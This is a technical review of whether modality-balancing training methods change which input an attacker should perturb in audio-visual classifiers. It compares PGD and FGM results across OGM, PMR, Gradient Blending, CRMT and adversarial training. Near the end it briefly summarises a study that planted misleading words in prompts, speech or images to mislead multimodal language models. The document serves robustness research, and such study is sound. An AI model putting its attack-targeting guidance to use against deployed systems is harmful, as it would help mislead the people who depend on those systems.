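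Jiang and colleagues got their best results by adding this to MLA, which trains the modalities in alternation. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.3% on CREMA-D and from 70.0% to 74.9% on Kinetics-Sounds. The gap in confidence between the modalities also narrowed, but they did not test the networks with a modality removed. The three best systems in their CREMA-D comparison all train the modalities in alternation, so by 2025 some of the most accurate methods had largely abandoned a single shared loss.

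### Why slower learning does not limit sensitivity

An attacker cares about how far a perturbation can move the output, which depends on the product of fusion weight and sensitivity. OGM-GE slows an encoder by multiplying its gradient by a factor k, which changes how fast the encoder's weights move but does not restrict the values they can reach. At a minimum of the joint loss the gradient is zero, so the scaled gradient is also zero. Apart from the noise it adds, OGM-GE can therefore settle at any solution that joint training can.

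In a network with one weight per layer, the sound's part of the score can be written as c·a·x, where a is the encoder's weight and c is the final layer's. The sensitivity is a, the fusion weight is c, and the vulnerability indicator is their product. In this example, the loss is lowest when the product is 4. OGM-GE multiplies the gradient of a by k but leaves the gradient of c alone. If k is constant and the steps are very small, a² − kc² stays constant during training. Both weights start near zero, so a ≈ √k · c from then on.

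Joint training corresponds to k = 1 and ends with a = c = 2. With k = 0.25, training ends with a ≈ 1.41 and c ≈ 2.83. The encoder is less sensitive, but the fusion weight is larger and the product ac is still 4, so a perturbation of the sound moves the score exactly as far as it does after joint training.

Real networks have many possible solutions, and training usually stops before reaching any of them, so balancing may well change vulnerability in practice. In the earlier estimates for Kinetics-Sounds, for example, a gradient-scaling method made both encoders less sensitive. But balancing could also make an encoder more sensitive. If an encoder already classifies its clips correctly, multiplying all its features by ten lowers PMR's loss, because every clip is then much farther from the wrong prototypes, but it also makes the encoder ten times as sensitive.

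The BalGrad experiments show most directly that reliance and sensitivity are separate. Reliance on images fell on Food-101, but the image encoder's features responded to pixel changes exactly as before because Kwon and colleagues kept the encoders frozen in their main tests. Any change in vulnerability had to come from the upper layers.

### Better accuracy without more equal reliance

Higher accuracy may not mean that a balancing method corrected an imbalance, although most papers on balancing report accuracy and treat an improvement as evidence that it did. OGM-GE, for example, scales the gradients and adds noise. On CREMA-D, Peng and colleagues raised accuracy from 51.7% to 59.0% with scaling alone and to 61.9% with scaling and noise. In a separate test, noise alone raised it from 51.8% to 60.2%, although noise does not favour either modality.

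The gains also vary greatly between studies, as these results on CREMA-D show.

| Study | Baseline | Gradient Blending | OGM or OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues (2022) | 51.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024) | 66.9% | 72.0% | 74.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | 68.9% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Vo and colleagues (2026) | 61.6% | 61.1% | 69.1% |

Part of the variation comes from ordinary training settings. Wei, Hu and colleagues raised their baseline from 61.9% to 66.9% just by reducing the batch size from 128 to 32, a gain more than half as large as the one OGM then added. The baseline used by Jiang and colleagues includes a separate loss for each modality. Gradient Blending, OGM and PMR all scored below this baseline on both CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds, which suggests that separate losses can provide much of the benefit without adaptive balancing.

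Direct measurements of balance also have limits. The ratio ρ fell when Wei, Hu and colleagues applied their methods to Kinetics-Sounds, but they note that it rarely approaches 1 because the modalities carry different amounts of information. Vo and colleagues trained new probes on the finished CREMA-D encoders. Combining their boost with OGM-GE reduced the gap in probe accuracy from about 12.5 points to 2.3, almost entirely by improving the weaker encoder, while Gradient Blending made the weaker encoder worse. However, probes measure how much information the features contain, not how much weight the fusion layer gives them, so a network with two equally good encoders could still rely mostly on one.

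### Whether reliance should be equal

Several researchers argue that balancing methods should not aim for equal reliance on all modalities. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) criticises earlier methods for treating all modalities as equally important. Wei, Luo and Luo's variance argument favours giving the noisier predictor less weight, and they based a training method called Asymmetric Representation Learning (ARL) on it.

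ARL compares how much the network currently depends on each modality with how much it should, according to the inverse of their variances. If the target ratio of sound to frame is 4 and the current ratio is 2, a softmax over the two ratios gives 0.88 and 0.12. ARL then multiplies the sound encoder's gradient by 1.88 and the frame encoder's by 1.12, which speeds up the modality already ahead. It also adds a separate loss for each modality so that the weaker encoder keeps improving.

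One weakness of ARL is that, in classification, it estimates variance from the entropy of each modality's predictions, so an encoder that is confidently wrong looks reliable and gets a larger share of the learning. High training accuracy can also mislead. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Multimodal Domain Generalization via Gradient Modulation and Projection*, point out that a modality that does well on the training data may generalise poorly to new settings, so their method also uses a measure of confidence about the domain the data come from.

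The coloured digits show that relying equally on both inputs can give a worse result than relying on one. With the balancing algorithm by Wu and colleagues, the joint network reached 91%, but its grey-image branch, which did not use the misleading colours, reached 99% by itself.

The probe-guided method also can't distinguish a modality that joint training suppressed from one that carries little useful information. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that it would amplify a modality containing only noise. On CREMA-D, the combined method greatly improved the weaker encoder, but on two sentiment datasets where text is nearly sufficient, the weaker encoders hardly changed. Slowing the stronger encoder can also hurt accuracy if neither encoder has learned much. On AVE, with about 4,000 clips and untrained encoders, adding both the boost and OGM-GE reduced accuracy by 4.6 points, while the boost alone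 slightly increased it.

Some newer methods therefore try to help the weaker modality without holding back the stronger one. *Asymmetric Reinforcing against Multi-modal Representation Bias* (2025) does this by estimating how much information each modality contributes alone and together with the others. A network trained with this method or ARL may keep a dominant modality by design, so an attacker who learns that a defender used a "balancing" method doesn't know whether the network relies equally on its inputs.

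## Whether balancing changes which modality to attack

In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of premise 4, that balancing would remove the attacker's target or shift it to another modality. After joint training, their removals and attacks on a Kinetics-Sounds network had shown that sound was both the dominant modality and the better target. They repeated these tests after training the network with three balancing methods.

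### Three balancing methods on Kinetics-Sounds

The methods were gradient modulation (OGM), which slows the encoder that is ahead; PMR, which adds a loss for the encoder that is behind; and Gradient Blending, which gives each modality its own loss. The table shows test accuracy, with an ℓ₂ budget of 1.0 for each PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | Video removed | Sound removed | PGD on video | PGD on sound |
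|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| OGM | 65.1% | 46.3% | 20.7% | 62.4% | 11.6% |
| PMR | 68.9% | 48.4% | 31.5% | 64.9% | 15.2% |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4% | 48.3% | 43.0% | 65.6% | 15.7% |

Sound remains by far the better target whichever method the defender uses. Single-step FGM attacks give the same order.

The OGM result is weak evidence for or against premise 4, because OGM did not balance this network. Without sound, the OGM network does slightly worse than the jointly trained one, and its clean accuracy is only 0.8 points higher. Such a small effect is not unusual. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* found that the improvements from balancing methods disappeared when the optimiser changed, and that longer training added little to OGM's results.

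Gradient Blending is a much better test. Its network loses 27.4 points when the sound is removed, compared with 41.3 after joint training, and 22.1 points when the video is removed, compared with 16.3. The network therefore relies on the two modalities almost equally. Yet it loses 54.7 points when the sound is attacked, slightly more than the 53.3 points the jointly trained network loses. The attack should have done much less damage than before if dominance had made sound the weak point.

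Gradient Blending and PMR raise the network's accuracy under an attack on sound by 4.7 and 4.2 points. But they also raise clean accuracy by 6.1 and 4.6 points, which accounts for most of the improvement under attack.

Gradient Blending does provide a better fallback when the sound is attacked. Its network classifies 43.0% of clips correctly from the video alone, but only 15.7% when it also receives the attacked sound. So on at least 27.3% of clips, the video is sufficient but adding the attacked sound causes a misclassification. The corresponding figure for joint training is 12%. A defender who could detect the attack and mute the sound would gain far more with Gradient Blending than with joint training, but none of the three methods includes a way to do this.

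### How CRMT trains a network

Yang and colleagues also designed a training procedure based on their theoretical bound, which they call Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). The bound says that a network resists larger perturbations if its modalities have large margins and small vulnerability indicators. In an ordinary final layer, the same weights determine both a modality's margin and its fusion weight, so it is hard to improve one without disturbing the other. CRMT separates them by writing the score for class k as

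score(k) = wₐ(k)·zₐ(k) + wᵥ(k)·zᵥ(k) + b(k).

Here zₐ(k) measures how far the sound features extend in the direction assigned to class k. These directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The weight wₐ(k) sets how much the sound counts towards class k. The video has its own directions and weights.

**Step 1** trains the whole network on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for small margins. For a clip whose right class is y, the penalty is

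log Σₘ Σₖ exp(zₘ(k) − zₘ(y)),

where m runs over the modalities and k over the wrong classes. Suppose there are only two classes, and on a trumpet clip the sound puts "trumpet" 4 points ahead and the frame puts it 1 point ahead. The sound contributes e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018 to the sum and the frame contributes e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The frame's share is 95%, so 95% of the pressure to widen the leads falls on the frame. Under cross-entropy alone, with both weights equal to 1, the total lead of 5 points would leave an error of only 0.007 to train either encoder. Step 1 therefore keeps the weaker encoder learning after the stronger one has already classified the clip correctly.

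**Step 2** freezes the encoders and the class directions, and adjusts only the weights w to increase the smallest perturbation that could change the answer, according to the bound. In the same example, let the sound's values of z have a sensitivity of 3 and the frame's a sensitivity of 1. If each modality has one weight for both classes and the constants are zero, the bound is

(4wₐ + wᵥ) / (2√(9wₐ² + wᵥ²)).

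With equal weights, the bound for an attack on both modalities is 0.79. The best weights, wₐ = 0.44 for every wᵥ = 1, raise it to 0.83. They reduce the weight of the sound, which is the more sensitive modality, and so bring the two inputs closer to equally hard to attack. The bound for an attack on the sound alone rises from 0.83 to 1.04, while the bound for the frame alone falls from 2.50 to 1.39. The sound is still the weaker input because step 2 maximises the bound for an attack on both modalities, and the weights that achieve this also depend on how useful each modality is.

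Neither step requires an encoder to become less sensitive to its input. As with PMR's loss, scaling up an encoder's features can lower the step 1 penalty while making the encoder more sensitive. Step 2 can compensate by reducing that modality's weight, but it cannot change the encoder.

In tests on UCF101, where the modalities are video frames and optical flow, each step alone improved accuracy under attack, particularly for large perturbations, and the two together worked best. The right-angled directions alone did not help. Step 1 made the estimated vulnerability indicators more even across the modalities, while step 2 alone made little difference, perhaps because adjusting the weights achieves little if one encoder has learned poor features.

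### The dominant modality changes but the target does not

On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT raises clean accuracy to 75.8%, 11.5 points above joint training. Accuracy is 56.0% without video and 59.1% without sound, so video has become the dominant modality by a small margin. Yet an attacker would do more damage by perturbing the sound. PGD on the sound lowers accuracy by 43.1 points to 32.7%, whereas PGD on the video lowers it by 7.6 points to 68.2%.

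This result also contradicts premise 3, which joint training on the same dataset had supported. The joint training comparison couldn't separate the effects of reliance and sensitivity, because sound was both the dominant modality and the better target. CRMT reverses the order of reliance without changing which modality is the better target.

The reversal is only 3.1 points, and the published results include no measure of variation between training runs. But it also occurs with larger ResNet34 encoders, where accuracy is 52.7% without video and 57.1% without sound. It does not occur with a transformer as the sound encoder, where CRMT leaves sound narrowly dominant (37.2% without video, 35.4% without sound), or with an intermediate-fusion network, where sound remains clearly dominant (52.1% without video, 31.7% without sound). On the Food101 pictures and texts, CRMT raises accuracy without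 the text only from 5.0% to 7.6%.

CRMT moved vulnerability in the direction that premise 4 suggests, but not far enough to change the target. An attack on the sound now does less than six times as much damage as one on the video, down from about 20 times. Attacks on the sound do less harm than before and attacks on the video do more, both of which a larger weight for video would cause.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the small budget per video pixel, which balancing cannot change. If the sound encoder also responds more steeply, the defender would have to shift much more weight to the video before attacking it became more effective than attacking the sound. The network would lose accuracy if the video weren't informative enough to justify that weight.

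Yang and colleagues also applied step 1 to their transformer for VGGSound. Accuracy under PGD went from 43.1% to 42.8% for attacks on the video and from 22.8% to 23.7% for attacks on the sound. They left out step 2, so the test shows only that improving the margins did little here.

### Attacks on both modalities

An attacker who can alter both inputs doesn't need to choose between them, so the defender needs to know whether balancing makes the network more robust overall. The next table shows accuracy when PGD perturbs both modalities with a budget of 0.5. This budget is smaller than the earlier one, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

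| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 26.8% | 43.1% | 5.6% |
| OGM | 27.0% | 37.7% | 6.9% |
| PMR | 33.1% | 29.2% | 5.9% |
| Gradient Blending | 34.4% | 20.5% | 17.4% |
| CRMT | 46.8% | 43.3% | 12.4% |

All three balancing methods helped at least slightly on Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound but hurt on UCF101. Gradient Blending had the largest effect on each dataset. It tripled accuracy under attack on VGGSound and halved it on UCF101. On UCF101 it also raised clean accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4%, so a defender who looked only at clean accuracy would have thought it helped.

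Yang and colleagues do not explain the UCF101 result. Balancing may give the attacker a second useful modality to perturb. If a jointly trained network hardly uses one modality, perturbing that modality has little effect, but a balanced network may rely on it enough to make it worth attacking. Testing this would require attacking the frames and the optical flow separately, and they did not report such attacks for this dataset.

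The weakness is also easy to miss with a simple attack. Under single-step FGM, the Gradient Blending network on UCF101 scores 43.2%, 7.4 points below joint training, while under PGD the gap is 22.6 points.

In another of their comparisons, between two methods designed for missing modalities, the network that relied more equally on video and sound was not more robust. On Kinetics-Sounds, UME-MMA, which builds on an ensemble of single-modality networks, scored 53.3% without video and 46.7% without sound. RMTL, which trains one network on joint and single-modality tasks, had a much wider gap, scoring 50.2% without video and 29.9% without sound. But when PGD perturbed both modalities, RMTL scored higher, at 34.5% against 31.3% for UME-MMA.

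### Comparison with adversarial training

Unlike balancing, adversarial training addresses sensitivity directly. Yang and colleagues tested the multimodal version that Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, both alone and combined with CRMT. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each Kinetics-Sounds network loses under attack, again with a budget of 1.0.

| Training | Video removed | Sound removed | PGD on video | PGD on sound |
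|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 16.3 | 41.3 | 2.7 | 53.3 |
| Gradient Blending | 22.1 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 54.7 |
| CRMT | 19.8 | 16.7 | 7.6 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial | 17.4 | 39.4 | 2.4 | 28.7 |
| CRMT and adversarial | 21.5 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 29.8 |

A defender can change how much a network relies on sound without much changing the damage from attacking sound, and vice versa. Gradient Blending reduces the reliance by a third and leaves the damage unchanged, while adversarial training nearly halves the damage and leaves the reliance almost unchanged.

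The adversarially trained network scores 63.2% when PGD perturbs the video and 36.9% when it perturbs the sound, so sound is still the better target. However, attacking the sound now does less harm than removing it, which lowers accuracy to 26.2%. On at least 10.7% of clips, the network answers correctly when the sound is attacked but not when it is removed.

A defence in Tian and Xu's 2021 study makes the learned features more compact without training on attacked clips, and its results show a similar pattern. Removing the sound lowers the network's score by 38.8 points, and attacking the sound lowers it by 31.3.

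Combining CRMT with adversarial training gives the best accuracy under attacks on the sound, 46.4%. The combined network loses slightly more points to the attack than the one with adversarial training alone, but it does better because its clean accuracy is 76.2% instead of 65.6%. It also shows the clearest reversal of reliance. Removing the video lowers its accuracy by 7.9 points more than removing the sound, yet attacking the sound still does more than four times as much damage as attacking the video.

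Yang and colleagues argue that CRMT significantly reduces the disparity between attacks on the two modalities, based on a comparison of adversarial training with and without CRMT. The reduction is small at a budget of 1.0, where the accuracy gap between the two attacks is 26.3 points without CRMT and 23.4 points with it.

Adversarial training also accounts for most of the robustness to attacks on both modalities. On UCF101, accuracy under these attacks is 59.8% with adversarial training alone, 60.2% with adversarial training and CRMT, and 43.3% with CRMT alone. On VGGSound, the corresponding figures are 40.9%, 41.4% and 12.4%. Adding CRMT to adversarial training makes a large difference only on Kinetics-Sounds, where it raises accuracy from 50.7% to 60.2%.

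In 2025, Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested the combined method on their eight Kinetics-Sounds networks, using their attack that pushes the sound and video features apart. Defences that included adversarial training beat the others by 10.9%. The combination with CRMT came second, 2.28% behind the team's own form of adversarial training. The result extends the evidence to more kinds of network, but it doesn't show which modality was the better target because the attack always perturbed both.

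These defences, such as VARMAT from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, are designed to reduce vulnerability itself, whether or not the network has learned evenly from its modalities.

### Newer balancing methods

There are no published results for gradient attacks on one modality at a time against any of the 2025 or 2026 balancing methods covered here. Vo and colleagues compare methods by their ordinary task scores on eight benchmarks. *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (2026) does the same on six datasets, where its method has the best score on every measure. These comparisons show whether balancing improves accuracy on clean data, but not how it affects robustness to attack. On UCF101, Gradient Blending improved clean accuracy but made the network much easier to attack.

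*Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* comes closer, because it tests altered inputs. Its method, CAL, estimates a modality's contribution by multiplying the drop in the log-probability of the right class when the network does without that modality by the modality's potential, which combines its room for improvement with its recent progress. CAL then gives the largest boost to the encoder with the highest contribution. On the audio-visual dataset AVE, this gave 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for slowing the stronger modality, 72.2% for leaving the gradients alone and 71.0% for boosting the low-contribution modality.

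CAL also compresses each modality's features to discard information the task doesn't need. This could make an encoder less sensitive, but it is unclear which encoder would benefit most. According to its description, CAL compresses low-contribution modalities more strongly, but its formula gives less weight to preserving useful information when a modality's contribution is high, which would seem to compress the high-contribution modality more.

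The robustness tests add random salt-and-pepper or Gaussian noise. With heavy salt-and-pepper noise in the test data, CAL scored 69.8% on MVSA-Single, a sentiment dataset of images and texts, while the best competing method scored 61.0%. The paper describes CAL as robust even when strong modalities are attacked, but it includes no gradient attacks and does not report separate results for noise in each modality.

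Gong and colleagues also tested random noise, although they had derived a bound on the worst possible perturbation. Their method uses the modality with more confidence in the right class and a larger margin to train the other to rule out wrong classes. Adding it to a simple late-fusion network for CREMA-D raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.7% on clean data and from 52.4% to 57.3% with heavy Gaussian noise. The absolute gains are about the same, so much of the improvement under noise could come from the better clean accuracy. They leave adversarial settings to future theoretical work.

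Noise tests can also rank methods differently from gradient attacks. When Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both modalities of Kinetics-Sounds, joint training scored 52.5%, adversarial training 52.4% and Gradient Blending 46.2%. Under PGD on the same dataset, adversarial training is almost twice as accurate as joint training, and Gradient Blending is also more accurate than joint training. CAL's performance under noise therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance under attack, or which modality an attacker should perturb.

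### Other networks and other sensors

The case against premise 4 rests mainly on Kinetics-Sounds with ResNet18 encoders, the only combination of dataset and network design in which Yang and colleagues attacked each modality separately for all the balancing methods. A larger perturbation budget for video than for sound could also change which modality to attack, or make balancing matter more.

Among other networks for the same dataset, Li and colleagues found video to be a much better target than sound with their encoders, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues had a network that relied mainly on video. Balancing these networks would mean strengthening the sound, and nobody appears to have tested whether that would make sound a better target. Using pretrained encoders can also matter more than balancing. On a three-modality version of UCF101, pretraining raised a CRMT network's clean accuracy from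 56.4% to 85.1% but lowered its accuracy under PGD from 43.1% to 26.2%.

Large multimodal language models may have no single best modality to attack. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) planted misleading words in the prompt, in speech or in the picture. On the WorldSense benchmark, the words worked best in the prompt against Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but in the picture against Gemini 3.7 Flash. These attacks insert readable content instead of small perturbations, and the study did not retrain the models to balance their modalities.

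No test seems to have attacked the same driving-system detector before and after balancing. The closest evidence comes from adversarial training of camera-LiDAR detectors, which often protected one sensor but made the other more vulnerable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked five existing camera-radar models, two for object detection and three for depth estimation, one sensor at a time. Blurring or optically distorting the camera image did far more harm than altering the radar points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' strong dependence on the camera and partly to how the models filter radar measurements and weight them by confidence. Balancing the training might reduce the dependence on the camera, but the models would still remove or discount some of the altered radar points.
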